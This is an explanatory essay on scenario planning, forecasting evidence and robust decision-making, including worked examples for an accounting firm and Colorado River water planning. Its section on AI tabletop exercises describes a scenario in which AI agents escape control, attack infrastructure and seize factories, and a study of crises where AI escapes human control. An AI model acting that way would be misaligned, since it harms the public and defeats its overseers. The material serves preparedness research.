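The reply is convincing if the planner only wants to question an assumption. But passing four tests doesn't show that a plan is safe, since the next combination might still ruin it. A planner also can't use scenarios to question an assumption that the scenario writers never noticed.

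Planners can reduce this problem by starting from the plan, listing what has to be true for it to work, and writing a story in which each of those assumptions proves false. Both of the university's building plans assume that students will still want to study on campus. If AI tutors lead most of them to study from home, either building could stand half empty in all four futures.

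## Do scenarios and simulated crises improve decisions?

Writing four scenarios changed what the university's planners wanted to build, but that doesn't show they chose better. People who recommend writing scenarios say it leads to more accurate forecasts, wider thinking, faster reactions and better results. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a method could easily widen people's thinking while making their forecasts worse.

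Organisations that used scenarios and gained nothing rarely write about it, so success stories like Shell's can't settle whether scenarios improve decisions. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes such stories as extremely weak evidence and notes that few researchers have evaluated the method rigorously. Most of the controlled experiments used students as participants.

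### Do scenarios widen people's thinking?

People are often too sure of their estimates. A manager might be 90% confident that next year's profit margin will be between 8% and 10%, when managers who give ranges that narrow are right only half the time. Scenarios should help by making it easier to imagine a margin of 3% or 14%.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested scenarios on MBA students, who forecast strategic issues of their own choice, such as a firm's market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. But he had no control group, so some of the students may have widened their ranges because he asked them twice.

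*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) used a control group and found the opposite. In the study, 186 students read one scenario, two or none, then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made them more confident, and reading two didn't reduce the effect.

One possible explanation is that Schoemaker's students had to write their own scenarios, while Kuhn and Sniezek's students read ones written by someone else. A person who has to work out how their own firm could lose money may take that possibility more seriously. If so, the university will probably learn more by writing its own AI scenarios than by reading published ones.

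The wording of the instructions also matters. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people for extreme values of the forces that might shape the future. People asked for "plausible" extremes answered much like those asked for "probable" ones, and only the word "surprising" made a clear difference. Shell's requirement that its scenarios be plausible may therefore stretch people's thinking less than its planners hoped.

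Scenarios may also make people less sensitive to how a choice is worded. A manager might approve a plan that "keeps 600 of 1,000 jobs" but reject the same plan if it "cuts 400". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced this framing bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. *Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design* reports small improvements in six of seven decision-making practices among engineers and students, again based on a questionnaire.

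The people who run a workshop can bias it without meaning to. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates received one-sided information about the business environment before writing scenarios, and this greatly changed what they wrote. A university that opens its workshop with a talk from an AI company will probably produce different scenarios from one that invites a sceptical judge.

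### Experts judging 30-year investments

The best evidence about experienced planners comes from American transport. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran day-long workshops for three public agencies that were choosing roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included transport executives, company owners and government planners. The first two workshops followed the same steps:

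1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer.
3. Each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. The experts then answered the original questions again.
4. All the groups compared their results, and the experts answered a third time.

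At the second workshop, 69% of the judgements changed between the first and last questionnaires, but average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. There was no clear overall change in confidence at the first workshop either. The scenarios therefore led these experts to reconsider particular projects but didn't make them less confident overall.

The experts' judgements usually moved in the direction of the scenario they had just discussed. Among changed judgements, 69% of those about investments that a group considered wasteful in its scenario became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. This link is partly circular, because the same experts voted on which investments were wasteful. Experts who started out certain changed about 36% of their judgements, while less certain experts changed about 70%.

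The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, from building specific projects to setting money aside and choosing the projects later. Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and support for the two most flexible rose from 20% to 34%.

None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies were using them to make real plans. Some experts might have changed their answers after any full day of discussion, even without scenarios. The experts also weren't accountable for their recommendations. A flexible plan can be the worse choice if it costs more and the agency never uses the flexibility, and nobody will know for decades whether the new recommendations were better.

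### Do scenarios make forecasts more accurate?

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues ran an experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). They randomly assigned volunteers to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training or no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and map them on decision trees. The probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

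Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training helped more. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2. Among people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the corresponding scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36.

The scenario training also included warnings about common mistakes, such as giving a set of outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These warnings may have helped as much as the scenarios. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for 2035.

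Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the graphs were wrong by 16.9 units on average. Those who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario were wrong by about 24, and they made worse production decisions. They were as overconfident as the other students about how much demand might vary.

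The students seem to have paid more attention to whichever scenario matched the latest week. After a good week, the optimistic story appeared to explain a rise that was due only to chance. Someone reading a scenario of very fast AI progress just after an impressive model release could easily make the same mistake. But the experiment was an unfavourable test of scenarios, because demand was random and the stories couldn't contain anything useful about it. A scenario about AI can draw attention to a law or a bottleneck that matters.

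### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Suppose the university's planners think there is a 40% chance that AI will do nearly all of a junior lawyer's work by 2035. If it does, they think there is a 50% chance that the law will stop requiring a lawyer's signature:

- AI does nearly all junior work: 40%
- AI does nearly all junior work *and* the law drops the signature rule: 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

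Adding an event to a scenario can never make it more likely, because every future that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one. But the longer version often feels more likely because it explains how things happen, and judging it so is called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave it about three times the probability.

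Schoemaker thought planners could make good use of the mistake. A vivid story that makes an unlikely future feel more likely may offset people's tendency to ignore unlikely futures altogether, but nobody controls how large the effect is.

A related problem, the unpacking effect, is that splitting a possibility into parts makes it seem more likely. Suppose the planners give a 30% chance that the university will have too few law students to fill its building, and a 70% chance that it will have enough. They then list three ways it could have too few: AI replaces junior lawyers, students choose online degrees, or fees rise sharply. Each sounds believable, so they give each 20%, and the total becomes 60% + 70% = 130%. If they scale everything down to add up to 100%, the chance of too few students is 60 ÷ 130, or 46%, which is about half higher than their first estimate even though they have learned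 nothing new.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found this effect in experts when he asked them, around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, whether Canada would break up. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports that the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes at first added up to 100%. After Tetlock had them consider many combinations of election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the total rose to an average of 158%.

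The effect was strongest in "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209%, and even after they adjusted them to add up to 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. The experts also considered scenarios for Japan's economy, and according to Econlib (2006), the exercises led people to raise the probabilities of events that never happened.

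Imagining more possibilities is still useful when people have overlooked something important. Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, so an exercise that raised their estimates might have made them more accurate. A planner can reduce the unpacking effect by estimating the total probability before dividing it among the causes. If the chance of too few students is 30%, the probabilities of the three causes have to add up to 30% unless the planners have learned something specific that justifies a higher total.

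### Faster reactions and higher profits

Managers often keep a strategy for too long because it used to work. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, studied this with a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. Imagining these futures helped less if players had done very well with the old strategy. Scenarios may therefore be least useful to the successful firms that most need to question their strategy.

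NASA's experience suggests that leaders can also reject scenarios they dislike. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a planning team at the agency's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios that took account of commercial spaceflight. Many leaders considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own. The centre later formed partnerships with industry and adopted some of the team's ideas. The scenarios may have helped, but a long-serving NASA insider led the study, and the growth of private space companies could also explain the change.

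Firms that plan for the long term tend to earn more. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profitability. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed how well large firms were preparing for the future in 2008, then compared the firms' profitability in 2015. The well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than average.

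These correlations are weak evidence because profitable firms can more easily afford planners. Suppose 50 firms have a profit margin of 12% and another 50 have a margin of 4%. Forty of the richer firms use scenarios, but only ten of the poorer ones do, and the scenarios have no effect at all. The average margins are:

- with scenarios: (40 × 12% + 10 × 4%) ÷ 50 = 10.4%
- without scenarios: (10 × 12% + 40 × 4%) ÷ 50 = 5.6%

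Rohrbeck and Kum measured preparation seven years before profits, which helps to show which came first. The time gap can't rule out that good managers both prepare for the future and make money in other ways.

Many firms also use scenarios without letting them affect decisions. Chermack and colleagues describe an analysis of climate scenarios at 24 major Australian companies, which found that many treated the work as "box-ticking" and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. A study that counts every firm with scenarios as a user could therefore miss a benefit among those that take them seriously.

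### Rehearsing an AI crisis

A simulated crisis makes people respond to a scenario together, with incomplete information and little time. RAND used its "Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to cyber conflict in *Strategic Information Warfare*. By October 2025, its "Day After AGI" programme had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios, which took over 1,400 hours of participants' time (Girven). At two hours per session, that is about 13 people in each.

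*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which a total of 50 participants played the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Participants first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, and were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

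The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if an AI agent had, they wanted China's help to shut down networks before the agent spread. The US could hardly do both. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

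They also found that they lacked tools and information they needed. They wanted to switch off dangerous machines selectively, but doubted that the government could do so or even knew which machines were at risk. Some pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the phone and computer networks needed to coordinate a response. Two groups disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

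In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises they ran with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally or only makes existing ones worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

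*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had trouble deciding whether this was a national emergency, and spent time debating it when they could have been responding. They concluded that governments should agree beforehand on thresholds for what counts as an emergency.

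### What a rehearsal can and can't show

These exercises are good at exposing gaps. If a minister asks for a list of vulnerable power stations and learns that nobody has one, that is a real problem, however unlikely the scenario is. Several groups with different members ran into the same problems, which makes it less likely that one persuasive person led a group to them.

The exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, because the designers decide that it happens. They also can't show that a response would work. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the designers withheld the attacker's identity, so it is unsurprising that participants wanted to know it. Participants could also ask for new capabilities without giving anything up. RAND would have learned more about their priorities by making them choose between backup power for hospitals and a laboratory to analyse hostile AI.

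Who takes part also matters. RAND counted only 17 current or former government officials among the 50 Robot Insurgency participants, and 11 of those were in a single session. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, who might behave differently from the people who would decide in a real crisis.

Smith and colleagues didn't test whether taking part made anyone better at handling a crisis. They plan to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving participants a way to identify the attacker quickly. RAND could give this to a random half of the groups and measure whether they agreed on a response sooner or made fewer mistakes than the others. The results would be stronger evidence than a list of what participants wanted, though they wouldn't show what would happen in a real crisis.

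### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed that planners combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners first write several scenarios for the distant future. For each one, they list events that would probably happen in the next year or two if the world were heading that way, and ask forecasters how likely those events are. This gives forecasters questions they might not think of themselves and helps planners see which scenarios deserve more attention.

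Suppose the university wants to compare "familiar practice", in which firms still train many junior lawyers, with "fewer juniors". It asks forecasters whether law firms will advertise at least 20% fewer trainee posts in 2028 than in 2027. The planners think there is a 70% chance of this if the world is heading for "fewer juniors" and a 10% chance if it is heading for "familiar practice". If w is the probability of "fewer juniors" and these are the only two possibilities:

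forecast = 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w)

A forecast of 40% implies that w is 50%. If the forecast rises to 55%, w rises to 75%, and the university has a reason to reconsider its building before the posts disappear. In practice the planners would want several questions, because a recession could also cut trainee posts. They would also have to include the other two scenarios and the possibility that none of the four is right.

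The Forecasting Research Institute has already combined the two methods in a simpler way. It asked economists how likely rapid AI progress was and what growth they expected if it happened. A finance ministry can use the answers to judge how seriously to take the scenario and what it might mean for the budget.

No published trial seems to have tested yet whether planners who use the combination make better decisions than those who use scenarios alone. Mellers and colleagues compared scenario training with probability training, but didn't design their experiment to test the two together. The answers to short-term questions in the institute's earlier tournament didn't settle the forecasters' disagreement about long-term risks, which is another reason for caution. The method works only if planners can find events that are much more likely in one scenario than in another, and that happen early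 enough to be useful.

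## How does robust decision-making choose without agreed probabilities?

The university's planners could turn a forecast about trainee posts into odds for their scenarios because they agreed on how likely the cut was in each one. People choosing a plan together often can't agree on such figures. In robust decision-making, they start with a plan instead of a forecast. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures on a computer, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to fix those failures.

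Robust decision-making grew out of arguments at RAND about computer models of war. Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to retake them. Both sides' forces were public knowledge. Some RAND analysts favoured combat simulations, and sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict the result before the fleet arrived. The simulations' supporters declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The analysts who later developed the method concluded that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a model that can't predict the winner may still help a commander decide which ships to bring.

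Lempert and colleagues set out the method in 2003. They wanted planners to ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) pointed out that a forecast can cause trouble even before it proves wrong, because people may argue about it and never get to the plan.

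### Starting from the plan

Suppose an accounting firm has to decide how many junior accountants to recruit over the next five years. The partners and an analyst could work through five steps:

1. They list the uncertainties they can't control, such as how much bookkeeping AI will do; the choices open to them, such as recruiting or retraining; the relationships that link choices to results, which the analyst writes as a computer model; and the measures of success, such as yearly profit.
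2. The analyst runs each plan through thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties.
3. Software searches the results for conditions that the failures have in common. This is called scenario discovery.
4. The partners change the plan to cope with those conditions, and the analyst runs it again.
5. They compare the plans that remain, weighing what each one costs against the failures it avoids.

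Most groups repeat these steps several times, because seeing how a plan fails often suggests a new plan or an uncertainty they had left out.

In scenario discovery, the analyst looks for a short description that fits most of the failures and little else. Two measures show how good a description is:

coverage = failures that fit the description ÷ all failures

density = failures that fit the description ÷ all futures that fit the description

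Suppose the firm plans to keep hiring as it does now, and this plan loses money in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The analyst tries three descriptions, each adding a condition to the previous one.

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do over 70% of bookkeeping | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| …and the tax office accepts returns that no accountant has checked | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
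| …and the firm's largest client leaves | 50 | 48 | 24% | 96% |

The one-condition description covers nearly every failure, but the plan works in more than half of the futures that match it. The plan fails in almost all the futures that match the three-condition description, but that description misses three-quarters of the failures. The partners would probably use the two-condition description, which gives them two specific things to watch and plan for. A common algorithm finds such descriptions by starting with all the futures and trimming a thin slice off the range of one uncertainty at a time, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the density of failures.

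The 83% is a share of simulated futures, and the analyst decided how many of each kind to simulate, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail under those conditions.

The descriptions that scenario discovery produces serve the same purpose as scenarios that planners write by hand, but planners don't choose them in advance. A university that builds scenarios by combining two uncertainties has to guess which two matter, whereas scenario discovery identifies the ones that make a particular plan fail. However, the software can search only the uncertainties that somebody put into the model.

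### Water planning in the American West

Water agencies have used the method for nearly 20 years. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale supplier in Southern California, planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND tested it against 200 possible futures up to 2030. The agency counted the plan as failing if total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate.

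The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures. RAND varied six uncertainties, but high costs came only from a combination of three: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water.

RAND then tested changes to the plan. Failures fell to about 30 if the agency took the same first actions but also compared supply and demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large. The agency chose this version and decided to expand recycling and store more surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures. Doing everything on the list would have removed nearly all of them but been harder to carry out. RAND lacked good data on what the extra measures would cost, so the agency had to compare the plans by difficulty, which is a rough way to decide how much protection is enough.

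Lempert and colleagues say the analysis helped the agency win support from customers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, since a doubter can accept that a plan would fail in a drier climate without believing that the climate will get drier. But the claim comes from RAND, which did the analysis.

The Colorado River, a much larger case, supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states, as well as farms and cities in Mexico. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between the upper and lower states (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) gives several reasons for treating the river as a case of deep uncertainty, including a drought of unexpected length and severity, widely differing projections of flow and demand, and users with conflicting priorities.

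Between 2010 and 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven Colorado River basin states studied how the river might meet demand for water until 2060. They combined many possible river flows with six projections of demand and two ways of operating the system, which gave 23,508 futures. A model simulated 12 reservoirs month by month in each future. One of the main goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

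Under current management, the lake was at risk if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. The river had been that dry before, so this danger didn't depend on any climate model.

The planners then compared packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. In futures where the river's flow declined, the packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well.

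No package was best in every future. Carrying on as before left the region far short of water in dry futures, and building everything at once wasted money in wet ones. Packages that added measures only as the reservoirs fell did reasonably well in both. The states have since gone ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret.

A follow-up analysis introduced probabilities at the end. Anyone who thinks there is at least a 30% chance of a severe decline in the river should expect even the full list of measures to fall short and start considering larger changes, such as water markets. People who disagree about the exact chance can still use that threshold.

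The bureau is still using this approach for the rules that will govern the river after 2026. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) reports that the bureau has combined four methods of projecting river flow because each has weaknesses. The bureau aims to find conditions that would lead to bad results rather than predict the flow.

In both cases, planners used the method to find a plan's weak points and agree on improvements. Neither case shows that the new plans work better than the ones the agencies would otherwise have adopted, because much of the period the plans cover is still in the future.

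### Three plans for an accounting firm

A small choice doesn't need a simulation. Suppose the accounting firm has narrowed the possible futures to four. In "plateau", AI stays about as useful as it is now. In "steady gains", it improves gradually. In "abrupt automation", it takes over most accounting work within a year or two. In "reversal", regulators and clients turn against AI, and firms have to hire people back.

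The partners have three plans. They can keep hiring, automate fast, or make a staged change, in which they recruit fewer juniors each year and train the staff they have for advisory work. They score each plan from 0 upwards in each future. Regret compares that score with the best one available:

regret = best payoff in that future − the plan's payoff in that future

The table gives the payoffs, with the regrets in brackets.

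| Plan | Plateau | Steady gains | Abrupt automation | Reversal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hiring | 10 (0) | 8 (1) | 1 (7) | 9 (0) | 7 |
| Automate fast | 4 (6) | 9 (0) | 8 (0) | 2 (7) | 7 |
| Staged change | 8 (2) | 8 (1) | 6 (2) | 7 (2) | 2 |

If the partners follow the minimax regret rule, which minimises their largest possible regret, they should choose staged change. Staged change is not the best plan in any of the four futures, so a firm that planned only for the future it thought most likely would never choose it.

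The partners could also decide what result is good enough and look for a plan that achieves it, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes "robust satisficing", choosing the option that gives a good-enough result in the widest range of circumstances. Suppose the firm needs a payoff of at least 6 to cover its rent and salaries. Staged change is the only plan that achieves this in all four futures. The "keep hiring" plan does so in three, and "automate fast" does so in two.

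### Does every choice imply odds?

So far the partners haven't used any probabilities. Now let p be the chance of abrupt automation, and suppose the other three futures share the rest equally. The average payoffs are:

- keep hiring: 9(1 − p) + 1p = 9 − 8p
- automate fast: 5(1 − p) + 8p = 5 + 3p
- staged change: 7.67(1 − p) + 6p = 7.67 − 1.67p

"Keep hiring" has the highest average if p is below about 0.21, "staged change" if p is between about 0.21 and 0.57, and "automate fast" if p is above about 0.57.

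Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object that the partners have assumed some odds whether they meant to or not. If they choose staged change and care about the average result, they are acting as if p lies between 0.21 and 0.57. More generally, under fairly broad conditions, any plan that can't be improved on in one future without a loss in another is also the best plan for some set of probabilities. Bayesians conclude that people who refuse to state their odds still have odds that nobody can check.

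Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss the philosopher John Broome's view of climate policy. Broome accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but he still advises policymakers to make their best estimates and choose the policy with the highest expected value.

Supporters of robust decision-making can accept that choices imply odds and still deny that people must agree on a probability before choosing. Three partners who put the chance of abrupt automation at 25%, 40% and 55% can all support staged change. A fourth who puts it at 10% would rather keep hiring, but the partners then only need to discuss whether the chance is above or below about 21%, the point at which staged change becomes the better option.

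Acting on a best guess can also lead to a worse result if the guess is wrong. Suppose the partners' best guess for p is 0.2. They would then average 7.40 if they keep hiring and 7.33 with staged change, so Broome would advise them to keep hiring. If p is 0.5, they would average only 5.00 if they keep hiring, but 6.83 with staged change. By choosing staged change, the partners would give up an average of 0.07 if p is 0.2 to gain 1.83 if p is 0.5.

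A Bayesian would call this ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If the partners think p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, their overall probability is 0.35, and staged change has the highest average at that figure. Here both approaches lead to the same plan and differ mainly in when people argue about probabilities. Bayesians do so at the start, when any number might matter, while people using robust decision-making wait until they know which numbers would change the choice.

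Congress faced such a choice in 2007, when it debated whether to renew federal insurance against terrorism. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied 17 uncertainties over thousands of model runs to test whether the scheme would save taxpayers money. The results depended most on the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on how much Congress would later pay uninsured property owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed Congress would pay those owners nothing, and concluded that the scheme would cost taxpayers money. RAND found it would save money at almost any other level of payment. Members of Congress could see that the official estimates depended on a doubtful assumption without agreeing on the odds of an attack. Congress renewed the scheme, although it might have done so without RAND's analysis.

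An agreed range can hide other assumptions. The partners' range of 0.21 to 0.57 assumes that the remaining probability is split equally among the three other futures. If they are instead sure that steady gains are the only alternative to abrupt automation, the automate-fast option has the highest average at every value of p. They would also need to test how the choice changes with the other probabilities.

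Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related problem with counting the futures in which a plan succeeds. Suppose the firm needs a payoff of 8 instead of 6. The plan to keep hiring then succeeds in three of the four futures, and each of the other plans succeeds in two. The partners then split abrupt automation into three futures, starting in 2028, 2029 or 2030, and leave the payoffs unchanged. The plan to automate fast now succeeds in four of the six futures and the plan to keep hiring in three, so the top-ranked plan has changed even though the firm has learned nothing new.

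Counting futures amounts to treating each one on the list as equally likely, a probability judgement that nobody has defended. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners could partly avoid this objection by counting sets of odds that fit the evidence rather than counting futures. They aren't sure this works, and think the objection is harder to escape when planners count futures directly, as they usually do.

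The problem doesn't arise if a plan succeeds in every future, as staged change does when the firm needs a payoff of 6, because the plan still succeeds in all of them no matter how the partners divide them up. If no plan succeeds in every future, the partners should check whether splitting or merging futures changes which plan ranks first.

### How a plan nobody wants can change the choice

Suppose one partner suggests a fourth plan, which is to stop serving clients and build AI software for other accountants. It would pay 0 in plateau, 3 in steady gains, 14 in abrupt automation and 1 in reversal. The others dislike the idea, but the analyst adds it to the table.

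The best payoff in abrupt automation rises from 8 to 14, so the regret of each of the three original plans also rises by 6 in that future.

| Plan | Plateau | Steady gains | Abrupt automation | Reversal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hiring | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Automate fast | 6 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Staged change | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Build software | 10 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

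Fast automation now has the smallest maximum regret, so it ranks above staged change, even though the original payoffs are the same and the firm still won't build software.

Most people think a choice between two plans shouldn't depend on a third plan that they reject, a principle decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Violating this principle also makes the rule easy to manipulate, because a consultant who wanted the firm to automate fast could get that result by adding an extreme plan to the list that nobody would choose.

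One can defend the new result by saying that the partners learned from the fourth plan that abrupt automation offers large gains, and that staged change would miss more of them than they had thought. This defence is convincing if they might build the software, but not if they have ruled it out, because then they would never have made those gains anyway.

A minimum standard avoids the problem because it compares each plan with a fixed requirement rather than with the other plans. Staged change still has a payoff of at least 6 in every future, while the software plan does in only one. This works only if the standard applies to payoffs. Suppose the partners had asked for a regret of no more than 2 in as many futures as possible. Staged change would have met that standard in all four futures before they added the software plan, but in only three afterwards, which would tie it with keep hiring.

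Analysts who use robust decision-making often measure success by regret. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against this and prefer a standard of acceptable performance. They compare it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Under ordinary voting, similar candidates can split the vote. If 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, the mix wins, but if there are two versions of the mix and each gets 30%, the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, people who find both versions acceptable can vote for both. Choosing the plan that is best in the most futures has the same weakness as ordinary voting.

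A minimum standard is hard to choose. A standard of 6 favours staged change, while a standard of 8 favours keep hiring. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the robust decision-making literature on how small a regret must be to count as small, and they presume that planners must set their own limit. The firm can choose its number sensibly by basing it on something outside the analysis, such as the income it needs to repay a loan. The partners should also fix the number before they see the table, or they may pick one that favours the plan they already like.

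### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, one of the three people who proposed robust satisficing, also developed a method called info-gap theory. Planners start with their best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. They then work out how wrong the estimate could be before each plan's result falls below the minimum, and choose the plan that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the firm estimates that AI will do 30% of its bookkeeping in 2031. Plan A earns enough if the true figure is between 10% and 50%, so it tolerates an error of 20 points in either direction. Plan B earns enough only if the figure is above 20%, so it can fail if the estimate is off by 10 points. Info-gap theory favours Plan A.

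The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap theory "voodoo decision theory". The theory is meant for severe uncertainty, when the best estimate is probably far from the truth, but it judges plans by what happens near that estimate. Plan B works across 80% of the possible range and Plan A across only 40%. Sniedovich also showed that the method is a form of worst-case analysis, which Ben-Haim had denied.

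Ben-Haim's supporters reply that the estimate is the best information the firm has, so it is useful to know how wrong it could be before each plan fails. That is reasonable if the estimate rests on solid evidence, such as the firm's records from last year. It is much less convincing for AI, where forecasters have moved their dates by years within a few months. Robust decision-making avoids relying on a single estimate by testing plans across the whole range, but someone still has to set the range's limits.

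### Applications to AI

Few planners seem to have run AI policies through thousands of simulated futures. An August 2026 proposal for a consultancy that would do this says its author had not come across any such work in AI governance. Researchers have built many AI scenarios and forecasts, and some have modelled particular questions, such as how rival states might behave. Someone may have used the full method on AI without publishing it or without calling it robust decision-making.

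The closest recent work uses the method's principles without the simulations. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments prepare too narrowly when they rank risks by likelihood. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. The UK's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

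They therefore looked for abilities that a government would need in many different AI crises, and tested the idea in three steps:

1. They chose four kinds of crisis: AI that escapes human control, AI that helps a small group seize power, and the use of AI in biological attacks and in cyberattacks. Within each kind they chose scenarios to differ from one another as much as possible, for example by including both deliberate and accidental ones.
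2. They rated government capabilities, such as containing an AI system already in use, against every scenario. They asked whether the capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do.
3. They ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, for example counting only scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects, or only those that threaten human survival.

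Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this result holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing about which risks are most likely or how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability.

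In some scenarios where AI escapes human control, the government needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities and had no substitute for any of them. A government with 11 of the 12 might fail as badly as one with none, so improving its capabilities one at a time could bring little benefit until it had all 12.

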